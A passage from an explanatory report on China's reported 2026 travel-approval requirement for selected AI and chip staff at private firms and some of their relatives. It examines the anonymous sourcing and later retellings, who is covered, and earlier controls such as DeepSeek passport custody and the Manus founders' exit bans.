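# Who falls under China's May 2026 travel approval rule for AI staff

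## What was reported in May 2026?

According to news reports, some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) at private companies in China must get official permission before each trip abroad. Officials choose them based on how important they think each person is to the country, and have not published the list of names or the rules for compiling it. The financial news agency Bloomberg first reported the requirement on 26 May 2026, citing unnamed sources. On 28 September 2026, it reported that some spouses and children now needed permission too. Almost everything known about the requirement comes from these two reports.

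China's government has long controlled the foreign travel of certain people in the state sector. The more usual targets were executives of state-owned enterprises, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics, according to 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026) on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. In May, Bloomberg reported that a similar control had reached private business, where it had been far less common, according to the summary in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Tightens Overseas Travel Rules for AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026).

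Bloomberg named Alibaba Group and DeepSeek as examples. Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies, with businesses in online retail and cloud computing and its own family of AI models, called Qwen. DeepSeek is a start-up that became known worldwide in early 2025 for a powerful but cheap AI model (Fortune, 2025). Both count as private firms, although DeepSeek now has state investment. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, led an RMB 50 billion funding round in 2026 and kept full voting control. Major institutional investors, including the Chinese government, supplied RMB 30 billion of that, according to a press summary in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026).

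### The Bloomberg story

Bloomberg released the story at 16:12 Beijing time. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reproduces its opening paragraphs. Bloomberg wrote that government agencies had begun requiring people who do advanced AI work and whom officials consider strategically important to get approval from "relevant authorities" before going abroad. Under the reported rule, they may travel if the authorities agree, so the "curbs" in the headline are not a ban.

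Start-up founders, researchers and executives are among those affected. Nusca (2026), in the Fortune newsletter *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, noted that outsiders could not tell whether officials went by seniority or by role. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* also said it was unclear how far the measures reached within the industry.

May 2026 is when the requirement was reported, but probably not when it began. Bloomberg wrote in May that agencies "have begun" to impose it, and its September story described curbs already in place. *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the September story, dates the curbs from the beginning of 2026, while 黃 says only "earlier this year". Both may well be translations of the same English phrase, so they do not establish the month, but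 the practice could have been running for some time before anyone reported it.

The sourcing is thin, as it often is in reporting on Chinese security policy. Bloomberg cited no document or named source. It attributed the claim to "people familiar with the matter", who asked for anonymity because the issue is sensitive. More than one person therefore described the requirement to Bloomberg, but they could be officials, company managers or people on the list.

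Bloomberg also sought comment from representatives of DeepSeek and Alibaba and faxed a request to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the technology sector. None of them responded, according to the Bloomberg article as reprinted by the Indian news site ThePrint. Their silence is weak evidence about whether the story is right. A company that depends on official goodwill has little reason to discuss such a matter with a foreign news agency either way, and the ministry may not be the body that runs the list.

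Earlier in the year, Beijing had intervened against the $2 billion sale of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese origins and a Singapore headquarters, to the American company Meta. Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that the authorities had barred two Manus co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. Bloomberg's sources said the plan to restrict AI staff was not necessarily linked to Manus, though many readers connected the two. The sources also said that preventing technology leaks remained a key aim of policy.

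On the same day, Reuters published a three-sentence item, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026), which attributed the claim to Bloomberg and added that Reuters "couldn't immediately verify the report". News agencies often include a line like this when they pass on a competitor's exclusive. It means that Reuters had not independently confirmed the story when it published the item, not that it had found a reason to doubt it.

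### Official confirmation or denial

No Chinese ministry, embassy or spokesperson is known to have confirmed or denied the reports, but the evidence that none has done so is limited. The clearest evidence comes from the Foreign Ministry's regular press conferences, where foreign correspondents can question a spokesperson on the record.

On the day of the story, Bloomberg's own correspondent asked three questions at the Chinese Foreign Ministry's regular press conference, but none was about AI staff. They concerned Iranian uranium, a maritime initiative of the United States, Japan, India and Australia, and limits on bauxite exports from Guinea, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on May 26, 2026* (2026). AI staff probably didn't come up because the briefing normally starts at 3 p.m., and the story came out more than an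 hour later.

That explanation fits the following three days less well. Reuters and AFP correspondents attended each briefing but asked instead about a man who had reached South Korea in a rubber boat, a cave rescue in Laos, European trade measures and a Canadian warship in the Taiwan Strait. The ministry's transcripts for 27, 28 and 29 May contain no question about the travel curbs and no statement on them, so on the published record the spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not dodge the subject.

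However, a published transcript may be incomplete. Besides the Foreign Ministry, the immigration authorities and Chinese embassies answer press enquiries, and a reply to a single newspaper could easily escape wider notice. The record supports the statement that the Foreign Ministry did not publicly address the story in the week it appeared, but not the stronger claim that the Chinese government has never commented.

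### Why "rule" is a loose word

Legal rules normally have a text, an issuing body and a date, but none of these has surfaced for the approval requirement. There is no known decree, notice or application form. By contrast, Order No. 841, the State Council's new provisions on exit and entry, has 19 articles that lawyers such as Song and Guan, of the firm Han Kun, can analyze clause by clause, and it takes effect on 15 September 2026. Headlines from that month such as AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) concern the published order, not the unpublished list.

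People seem to learn that they need approval when an official tells them. The best evidence is the September story. In InternetUA's version, government agencies had recently begun telling AI specialists about the wider restrictions, and two sources told Bloomberg that agencies had already notified several people that their relatives' trips needed clearance. It is an inference that officials told the first group the same way in the months before May. The inference fits what Bloomberg reported then, since TrendForce described the authorities as placing individuals on lists. Authorities can use such a list without publishing anything, provided that someone contacts each person on it.

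On 3 June 2026 the regulatory news service MLex wrote of "new measures issued by the Exit-Entry Administration under the Ministry of Public Security" in *China tightens exit controls on top AI talent amid US tech rivalry* (2026). "Issued" suggests a written document, but MLex's public summary gives no title, number or date for the measures and quotes nothing from them. An internal notice that agencies circulated among themselves and never released would fit both MLex's account and Bloomberg's. Until such a notice appears, "rule" is shorthand for a practice in which officials tell particular people that they must ask before they travel.

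### Four kinds of travel control

Articles on this subject often run together controls that place quite different burdens on the traveller. Four of them matter here.

| Control | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Travel reporting | The person must tell the authorities about a trip but does not need their permission. | Some AI engineers at private firms already had to report plans for foreign travel before May 2026, according to the Bloomberg text in ThePrint. |
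| Approval requirement | The person must obtain official permission before each trip. | Selected staff at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval to go abroad, as Bloomberg Law reported. |
| Passport custody | An employer or state body keeps the passport and releases it for approved trips. | Academics, public employees and executives of state-owned enterprises have faced passport holds for years, as Nusca noted. |
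| Exit ban | The authorities decide that a named person may not leave China, and border officers enforce the decision. | Officials told two Manus co-founders in March 2026 that they could not leave, as Bloomberg Government relayed. |

Under travel reporting, the traveller still decides whether to go. Under an approval requirement, an official decides for each trip and can decide differently each time. A person under an exit ban cannot apply to travel until the authorities lift the ban. The ban in the Manus case came out of a particular inquiry, in which China's economic planning agency questioned the two founders about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them that they could not leave. Officials want to keep track of the people on the May list because of what those people know, and nothing in the story suggests that they are under investigation.

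An approval requirement can come with passport custody. Whoever holds the passport can stop a trip by not handing it over, without involving the border police. The two can also exist separately. A person may keep their passport at home and still have to ask before using it, so a report of one is not evidence of the other.

### One source behind many articles

Within days, technology sites, newsletters and policy journals in several countries had picked up the story. Nearly all of their coverage relies on Bloomberg's anonymous sources, so it does not independently confirm the report and would repeat any mistake those sources made.

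Most outlets credited Bloomberg, including Reuters, Fortune, TrendForce, heise online and The Decoder, in *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. ThePrint ran Bloomberg's text under a different headline. The reliance on Bloomberg is harder to see in policy and human rights publications. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, cites the Bloomberg report and then builds a policy argument on it. Human Rights in China's monthly digest, *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), repeats Bloomberg's headline word for word, but its summary presents the restrictions as settled fact.

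Paraphrases of Bloomberg's report also changed who was said to be covered. The opening line of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* applies the requirement to people working in AI at private firms, as if it covered all of them. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* limits it to talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek, which Bloomberg had named only as examples. Both differ from Bloomberg's wording, which describes selected individuals at an unstated number of firms.

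The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* credits the same Bloomberg report but makes a more serious change to it. It says top engineers and researchers at private companies are being asked to surrender their passports to their employers, while Bloomberg mentions passport-holding only at state-owned enterprises. The Next Web may have merged earlier stories about DeepSeek with the new one. Whatever the reason, its article is not good evidence that the May requirement involves passport custody. The same caution applies to any detail that appears in a retelling but not in the original, unless a new source accounts for it.

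MLex is the only outlet that may have had its own information. Its summary does not credit Bloomberg, uses the phrase "MLex has learned", and names an agency where Bloomberg referred only to relevant authorities. But the summary appeared eight days after Bloomberg's story and mentions the same two companies, so it could also be a reworking of that story. It does not identify MLex's sources. It is therefore a possible second confirmation, but a weaker one than its specific wording suggests.

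Bloomberg's return to the subject in September makes its original report somewhat more credible. It repeated the claim and again cited people who described the restrictions, this time including accounts of officials notifying particular specialists. Bloomberg probably would not have based a second story on the first if it had come to doubt it. But the sources were again anonymous, some may have been the same people, and no other news organisation has publicly matched the account with named sources or a document.

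## Which people need approval, and how are they chosen?

Officials decide case by case who needs approval, according to Bloomberg's sources. Nobody has published any names from the list, and no source has given a reliable count.

### The strategic importance test

Bloomberg's May report, reproduced in full in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), opens with two conditions for needing approval, advanced AI work and strategic importance. It later cites sources who said that the authorities add people to the list after assessing how critical they are to the country, "rather than just their seniority or place of employment".

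The rule therefore covers only people who do advanced AI work and whom officials regard as important. Many employees of a leading AI company could do advanced work without officials considering them critical.

The word "just" means that rank and employer can still count, although they don't determine who needs approval on their own. A chief scientist at a leading company is more likely than a new recruit to know how its best model works, so officials could reasonably treat the job title as evidence of importance. They could also treat the employer as evidence, since a researcher at a company with a world-class model probably knows more that is worth protecting than one at a company without such a model.

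Another possibility is that officials list some people because of their posts and others after assessing them individually. Bloomberg wrote that the authorities "are also adding" people based on their importance, and "also" could mean in addition to people listed by post. But the word may only connect the sentence to the previous one, which is about how unusual it is to restrict staff at private firms. The report doesn't contain enough detail to determine which reading is right.

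Bloomberg contrasted the new practice with passport custody at state-owned enterprises, where an employee's post determines whether the employer holds their passport. Post also determines who counts as classified personnel, who have access to state secrets and need approval by law to travel abroad. Because the new practice assesses people individually, it can cover someone with a modest job title at a private firm and leave out a vice-president.

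A plausible reason for not relying on rank alone is that a list based on job titles could miss people who became prominent recently and have not yet risen far in a company. Bloomberg wrote that much of China's best AI talent emerged after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, mostly at large technology companies and private start-ups, but it did not say this was why rank was not the deciding factor.

### What might make someone important

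No one has published the criteria for "critical importance", and Bloomberg's sources did not say which body assesses it. The May report gives two clues to officials' concerns: the aim of preventing technology leaks, and Bloomberg's description of elite AI engineers as strategic assets.

These concerns overlap, but they would not always put the same people on the list. If officials mainly fear leaks, they should look for people who know valuable secrets, such as how a company trained an unreleased model, even if those people are fairly easy to replace. If officials mainly want to keep talent in the country, they should look for people with rare ability, including some who know no secrets. The difference would also matter over time, because technical secrets go out of date faster than ability does.

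Some news outlets replaced Bloomberg's vague phrase with more specific wording. Business Today, an Indian magazine, wrote that officials look at people's relevance to "national technology priorities rather than job titles alone". Tom's Hardware wrote that they consider a person's impact on China's AI ambitions. Both kept the point that rank is not decisive, but they narrowed the test, since importance "to the country" could include things other than technical progress, such as knowledge of work done for the government. Nothing published so far justifies the more specific wording.

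### Who had been told by May

Bloomberg reported that the people already told about the restrictions included "a mix of startup founders, researchers and executives". It introduced the list with the word "among", so officials may also have told people in other jobs, such as engineers. Bloomberg discussed engineers elsewhere in the story but did not list them separately here. It may not have meant to distinguish them from researchers, since the two jobs often overlap in AI companies.

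Bloomberg did not specify how senior the researchers were. It called the whole group "key industry professionals", and its headline referred to "top AI talent", as Bloomberg Law shows. Not all researchers fit these descriptions, but they could include people who don't run laboratories, since a person can be among the best in a field without managing anyone.

The only employers Bloomberg named in connection with the requirement are Alibaba and DeepSeek. This supports the claim that some AI staff at both companies need approval, but it doesn't show that all of them do or that people at other companies can travel without approval.

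The Next Web also mentioned Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, but in connection with official instructions to refuse American investment without clearance. It noted that Moonshot had not commented on the travel curbs, which is not evidence that the company's staff are on the list. All three firms develop advanced AI, so officials could well have listed some of their staff, but no available report says that they have.

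In May, Bloomberg said it did not know how widely the restrictions would affect staff across the industry, what level of seniority officials might target, or which specific roles they might add. Its uncertainty about seniority supports the close reading of "rather than just", because Bloomberg would have had little reason to raise seniority if it no longer mattered.

The question about roles is harder to fit with the reported test. Adding a role to the list would presumably cover everyone who holds that job, which is closer to the older method of listing people by post. Bloomberg may have used "roles" loosely to mean the kinds of people officials might assess next. Or officials may be combining the two methods, assessing individuals now and adding whole categories later.

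### The September extension

The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) carries most of Bloomberg's September report. Agencies had told people about the wider restrictions, including prominent start-up founders and "the heads of strategically important companies in AI-related fields".

The description of company heads is new and depends on both rank and employer. In May Bloomberg emphasised the individual's importance, whereas here it refers to people who run strategically important companies. The two accounts are compatible if officials treat a person's position as evidence of importance, as the May wording allowed. "AI-related fields" also sounds broader than "advanced AI work" and might include companies that make chips or run data centres, but Bloomberg did not define the term.

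Officials may have listed some of these company heads before September. Bloomberg named them as people to whom agencies were explaining the wider restrictions. At least some had probably needed approval for months and were now learning that the requirement had grown, since executives were already among the people notified by May. Others may have been hearing about it for the first time.

#### Spouses and children

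The main change is that, according to The Business Times, direct relatives of certain AI and chip executives now need approval from Beijing before they go abroad, even for short trips. This is not an outright ban, either for relatives or for the specialists themselves.

Bloomberg limited this extension to "certain" executives whose work officials consider "paramount to state security". That phrase is stronger than the May report's standard, "critical importance to the country". Officials may be applying a stricter standard before they involve a person's family, which would make these executives a smaller group within the list. But the wording is weak evidence of this, because it could equally come from a different source or reporter.

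Bloomberg's sources said it was unclear whether the families of all the affected people had to comply. Being on the list does not necessarily mean that a person's spouse needs approval, and an outsider cannot tell from the person's job. The reporting gives no exact count. InternetUA relayed that agencies had already notified "several" specialists about family trips, but this covers only the cases that two sources mentioned, and the true figure could be much higher.

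The original rule, reported in May, depends on an assessment of the traveller, but an executive's relatives need approval because of the executive's work. A spouse may be a schoolteacher with no knowledge of AI, and nothing in the report suggests that officials assess the spouse's own importance.

Bloomberg mentioned spouses and children as examples of direct relatives, so parents may also need approval. It gave no age limit for children, which leaves it unclear whether the requirement applies to adult children who live on their own, or to a student who wants to return to a foreign university after a holiday at home.

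According to Bloomberg, the measures as a whole are meant to keep know-how and information from reaching the United States, but it did not explain why that required control over relatives. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, mentioned speculation that officials would justify the extension to relatives as protecting families' safety, while really wanting to stop whole households from leaving for good. This is a guess by unnamed observers, but the suggested motive is easy to understand, because an executive who travels alone while a spouse and children stay in China has a strong reason to return.

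According to 吳, some of China's existing travel restrictions on people in sensitive posts already affected their families. Bloomberg reported in September that such restrictions now also affected the families of executives in private AI and chip companies.

#### Chip executives

Bloomberg's May report discussed only people who work on AI. In September, Bloomberg referred to "AI and chip executives", but it didn't name any chip company or explain how officials choose among the executives. The addition of chip executives is not surprising, because advanced AI depends on large numbers of specialised chips and American export controls have made China's own chip industry more important to the government.

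Bloomberg reported that relatives of some chip executives need approval, but did not separately report that the executives do. They almost certainly do, because Bloomberg presented the family rule as a broadening of existing curbs, and controlling a spouse's holiday would achieve little if the executive could fly abroad freely. However, some chip executives may have needed permission under older controls, especially at companies with state owners, so the evidence does not establish that officials added chip executives to the AI list in September.

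The Bloomberg report does not cover chip engineers or researchers below executive level. 정 (2026), in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*, wrote more generally that agencies had notified some key personnel in AI and semiconductors. That could include engineers, but the article summarizes the same Bloomberg story and is probably not a separate finding.

#### A growing list

Beijing plans to add "relevant individuals" to the list over time, Bloomberg's sources said. These could be more specialists, more relatives, or both. The sources gave no target or timetable. A description of the list from September may therefore omit people who now need approval.

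Bloomberg's sources described people joining the list but did not mention anyone leaving it. They also did not say whether officials review earlier assessments or whether someone can ask to be removed.

### Mistakes about who is covered

Several articles about the two Bloomberg reports described a larger group than Bloomberg did. The clearest example from May is Tom's Hardware, which also calls the measure a "travel ban". Its first line is too broad, but the article later explains correctly that officials assess individuals.

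Similar mistakes followed in September, mostly about families. *기술유출 막겠다고 이 정도까지?* (도, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Herald Business, first correctly limited the family rule to certain AI and chip executives. It then said the change extended the restrictions to the immediate families of the people already subject to them. Bloomberg's sources had said they did not know whether all those families were included.

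The title of Monitor's Slovenian article *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) means that the top AI experts may not travel abroad, but the text explains that they need Beijing's permission to do so. The article also includes spouses and children among those affected, without mentioning that Bloomberg reported this only for certain executives.

Other outlets described a smaller group than Bloomberg did. Business Today changed "researchers" to "senior researchers" and "executives" to "key executives", and The Next Web wrote of restrictions on "senior AI researchers". Bloomberg's sources had said that officials look beyond seniority, which is one of the few specific things known about the test. The change probably seemed harmless because Bloomberg had used words like "top" and "key", but a researcher without a senior title who relied on either article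 might conclude that the requirement could not apply to them.

The Next Web also wrote that the number of people affected was growing from a handful of DeepSeek staff to "several thousand researchers". It gave no source for the figure, and Bloomberg's May report contains no estimate. The number may be a guess at how many people work on advanced AI in China's private sector. Even a correct guess would not give the number of people on the list, because officials do not list everyone who does such work.

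The headline of 星島日報's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026), from a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, misstates why a person needs approval. It refers to the families of 涉密人員 (classified personnel), a legal category Bloomberg did not use. Some people on the list may also belong to that category because they have access to state secrets, but Bloomberg's sources described an assessment of importance, not a search for people in classified posts.

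吳 presented Order No. 841 as the legal basis for the family extension, but Bloomberg wrote that China was implementing those rules "separately". 黃 explained that the order allows the authorities to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, whereas a person can be on the list without having broken any rule.

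黃 also kept the qualifications in Bloomberg's September report, including that it is unclear whether all families are affected. heise online followed the May report closely, applying the requirement only to people who work on advanced AI and whom officials class as strategically important. Neither article adds evidence, but both are more reliable on who is covered than the articles above.

### Six hypothetical people

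The table below applies the reports to six invented people. "Reported" means that Bloomberg's sources described people of this kind as needing approval. "Consistent with the test" means that no report describes such a person, but officials following the reported test could list them. "Unknown" means that the reports do not give enough information to say. None of these labels can show whether a real person in the same position is on the list.

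| Person | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Founder of an AI start-up | Reported | Bloomberg mentioned founders in both May and September. |
| Mid-level researcher training a leading model | Consistent with the test | Officials look at importance as well as rank. |
| Senior Alibaba manager outside AI | Unknown | Bloomberg described people who do advanced AI work. |
| Foreign citizen at DeepSeek | Unknown | Bloomberg did not discuss nationality. |
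| Former employee of an AI company | Unknown | Bloomberg did not say how long a listing lasts. |
| Spouse of a chip executive | Reported, for some | The requirement applies to relatives of certain executives. |

The evidence in the reporting is strongest for start-up founders, but founding an AI company doesn't automatically put someone on the list. A founder whose company sells a scheduling app built on another firm's model may do no advanced AI work, and officials may never have heard of the company. A founder whose company trains its own competitive models is much closer to the people Bloomberg described, particularly since the September report refers to "prominent" founders.

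The case for listing the mid-level researcher is fairly strong. Training a leading model is advanced AI work by any ordinary definition, the people notified included researchers, and a modest title offers no protection if officials judge importance directly. Such a researcher may also know details a foreign competitor would want, such as which training methods failed. But large models are built by big teams, and someone who maintains one small part of the process may not seem critical to anyone outside the company. Bloomberg did not report that officials had notified a mid-level researcher, so the evidence shows only that listing one would be consistent with the test.

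The reported wording suggests that the requirement does not cover everyone at a company. An Alibaba manager who runs warehouses for its online shops does not do advanced AI work, so they would probably not be listed, despite their seniority and employer. It is less clear whether the rule covers a cloud computing manager who supplies the machines on which Alibaba trains its Qwen models. That manager might not be an AI specialist, but the September phrase "AI-related fields" could include them.

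It is unclear whether the rule covers foreign citizens at DeepSeek, including Chinese-born researchers who have taken another nationality. A foreign employee might know the same secrets as a Chinese colleague, so if officials only wanted to prevent leaks, they would have equal reason to control both people's travel. But Bloomberg wrote about China's own pool of talent, and a foreign government could object if its citizen needed Beijing's permission to go home. InternetUA's Ukrainian summary described the restrictions as applying to Chinese citizens, but that qualification does not appear in the text carried by The Business Times, so InternetUA may have assumed it.

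It is unclear from the reported test whether a former employee would still need approval. If officials list people for their own importance and not simply for where they work, resigning should not remove someone from the list. Otherwise, a researcher could avoid the rule by resigning just before going abroad, taking everything they had learned with them. But Bloomberg described people who are "involved in advanced AI work", which no longer fits someone who has left the field. Moving to a rival AI company should make little difference, because the person would still be doing the same kind of work.

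A chip executive's spouse may need approval even for a weekend abroad, but only if officials consider the executive's work paramount to state security. It is less clear whether a researcher's spouse needs approval. Bloomberg referred generally to the families of "key personnel", but mentioned only executives' relatives when it described the actual requirement. A researcher could therefore be on the list while their spouse remains free to travel. If the spouse did need approval, the couple would probably find out only when an official told them.

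## What controls reached private AI staff before May 2026?

Before May 2026, Chinese officials mostly advised AI staff at private companies against some trips and asked them to report others. Two stricter cases were already public. In early 2025, DeepSeek's parent company reportedly held some employees' passports, and in March 2026, authorities stopped two founders of the start-up Manus from leaving China. The government announced its order to cancel the sale of Manus, but nearly everything else known about these controls comes from anonymous sources.

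### February 2025: advice to avoid the United States

At the end of February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States or its allies. Executives at leading companies in AI and other sensitive industries, such as robotics, were to visit these countries only if absolutely necessary, according to the Taipei Times summary (2025).

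Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* relayed that officials gave these directions in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang, the eastern province where Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters. GZERO Media (2025) also attributed the warnings to officials in those places. It is unclear whether local officials acted on their own or passed on a central government order, though similar advice in three places makes a common order more likely.

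Officials worried that experts who travelled could give away confidential information about China's progress. They also feared that the United States could have an executive detained and use the case in negotiations with China. Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the telecoms company Huawei, at American request in 2018. The fear of arrest helps explain why the advice singled out the United States and its allies, because experts could leak secrets in any country.

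People could still go, but they had to report their plans before leaving and, when they came back, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met.

In at least one case the advice worked much like a refusal of permission. The founder of a major Chinese AI start-up, whom the Journal did not name, cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing, so some control of this kind existed before the newspaper reported it. The Journal also reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Asia Business Daily attributed his decision to the advice, but the Taipei Times said only that he declined, and he could have had other reasons.

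All of this comes from the Journal's anonymous sources, and the other outlets were repeating its story. The White House and China's State Council Information Office did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

### Reporting a trip without asking permission

Bloomberg mentioned in May 2026 that some AI engineers at private firms had to report foreign travel in general. The Journal had described a similar practice a year earlier, but it applied to executives, who are usually more senior, and to trips to the United States and allied countries. Officials may have extended the 2025 practice to more people and destinations, or some companies may have had their own reporting rule. It is unclear when the engineers' duty to report began or how many of them it affected.

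Having to report trips can restrict travel even when nobody has the power to refuse them. An official who hears about a trip in advance can advise against it, and an engineer who expects questions afterwards may avoid an informal dinner with researchers from a foreign laboratory.

### March 2025: passports at DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the earliest known case of staff at a private AI company needing permission to travel. The original report matters because later articles disagree about when this happened and who was responsible. Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu wrote it for The Information, an American technology news site, under the title *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*. The Information's list of DeepSeek stories dates it 14 March 2025, about two weeks after the Journal's report.

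Osawa and Liu wrote that "in recent weeks" company executives had barred some employees who researched and developed AI models from travelling abroad freely. They cited three people familiar with the company.

NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports* says that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, kept the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not leave the country without approval. NDTV credits The Information for High-Flyer's role. Firstpost gives the same account, but both outlets were summarising the same article, so neither independently confirms it.

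The limits affected few people. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, and the limits applied only to some of those who worked on its models.

It is less clear who wanted the restrictions. Osawa and Liu wrote that company executives imposed them, and a company has its own reasons to keep researchers away from foreign competitors who might hire them. But in the same weeks, according to two other sources who spoke to The Information, Zhejiang provincial officials had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person. Zhejiang officials were also reportedly among those who had advised AI executives not to visit the United States. DeepSeek's executives could have been following an official instruction or anticipating one. The Decoder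 described the question as unconfirmed, and no later report has settled it.

Several retellings claimed more than the evidence supports. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* attributes the measures to China in its headline, but according to its text, High-Flyer took the passports. "Ban" is also too strong, since staff could travel with approval.

Passport custody at DeepSeek began in 2025, more than a year before Bloomberg reported the approval requirement. The Next Web mistakenly wrote in May 2026 that the controls had begun "earlier this year", though it also placed them shortly after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, which came out in January 2025. It is unknown whether High-Flyer still held the passports when Bloomberg published its report.

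### June 2025: a parallel in rare earths

Around the same time, the authorities were also tightening control over specialists in rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and electronics. China leads the world in separating and purifying these metals, and other countries that want to build their own plants have looked for experienced Chinese engineers.

On 25 June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that China's commerce ministry had recently asked rare earth companies for lists of their technical specialists. The lists were to include each person's expertise, education, research background and personal information, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Tightens Rare Earth Controls... Collecting Even Technicians' Personal Information*. TipRanks' *China asks rare-earth companies for information on experts, WSJ reports* adds that the ministry wanted a formal catalogue of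 Chinese experts to help officials make sure those experts did not go abroad and reveal secrets. One of the Journal's sources said some experts had been asked to hand their passports to their companies or to local authorities. The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025) lists the Journal's headline, which mentions the passports.

Reuters later published a similar report, carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, in which three people said some rare earth technicians had been ordered to surrender their passports. The three did not identify the government body that took the documents, but said the crackdown intensified after President Trump announced new tariffs in April 2025. Passport custody in this industry is better supported than the DeepSeek case because two news organisations with their own reporters have described it, though some of their sources could be the same people.

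The evidence for controls on relatives is much weaker. According to Asia Times (2026), the authorities have tried several measures in parts of the country since June 2025, after Chinese state media reported that many senior executives had resigned from state-owned rare earth producers. One measure requires family members of core personnel to apply well before they travel abroad. Employees in key posts must also tell their Communist Party organisation beforehand if their children plan to study overseas. Other measures bar such staff from working for similar foreign companies for three years after they leave, and put digital watermarks in internal documents so that the authorities can detect copies abroad.

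Asia Times did not say which regions or companies were involved, and it cited no document for the measures. No Chinese notice or news agency report has surfaced to confirm the rule for relatives. But the article appeared before Order No. 841 took effect, and so before Bloomberg's September report on the relatives of AI and chip executives, which means Asia Times cannot have borrowed the idea from Bloomberg.

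If the account is right, officials had already tried controlling a specialist's family in one strategic industry before they did so in AI. The wording leaves some doubt about how strict the rule was, because "submit applications" suggests asking for permission, while parents only had to report a child's plans to study abroad.

The comparison with AI also has limits. The resignations before the pilot measures were at state-owned producers, where the authorities have long controlled travel. Asia Times did not say whether private companies had to take part. The measures also seem to have depended on a person's job. Observers told Asia Times that specialists who had retired or resigned did not have to explain their travel plans unless they worked for a foreign firm.

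### March 2026: the Manus founders

Manus is an AI agent, a program that can browse the web, write reports and do other tasks with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025, the company turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews in *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

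Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus. It did not disclose the price, but a source told Reuters that the deal valued the company at $2 billion to $3 billion, and most reports use the lower figure. On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that it would assess the purchase, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*.

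The exit bans came in March, after the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. The Financial Times reported the bans on 25 March, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, according to Bloomberg Government. The bans kept both men from returning to Singapore, where they were based. They could still travel within China, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*.

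Manus and China's Ministry of Public Security did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the bans. Meta said the purchase complied with the law and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry", but it did not confirm that the founders could not leave.

The decision on the sale is much better documented than the exit bans. On 27 April the planning agency prohibited the foreign investment and required the parties to withdraw from the deal, in a one-line statement quoted in Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026). Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) attributed the decision to the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. Neither the statement nor the Xinhua report mentions the founders, so the government has confirmed the order to cancel the sale but not the exit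 bans.

Undoing the purchase took months. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), Meta had already described the two teams as "deeply integrated". On 11 August Manus told users that it would delete some data created since 29 December, when Meta acquired it, as it prepared to run independently again. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) attributed the separation to the Chinese ban. Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, was reportedly in talks to become Manus's biggest shareholder without taking control.

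Within days, the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the founders' exit bans. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) and Now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* relayed the story. Xiao had told employees that he expected to return to Singapore soon, and regulators had told Manus that its business would not suffer once it separated from Meta. By then, the bans had lasted about five months. The timing suggests that officials meant to keep the two men in China until the sale was undone, although nobody has said so on the record. The August reports did not say that the men had left.

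#### Was Manus the reason for the approval requirement?

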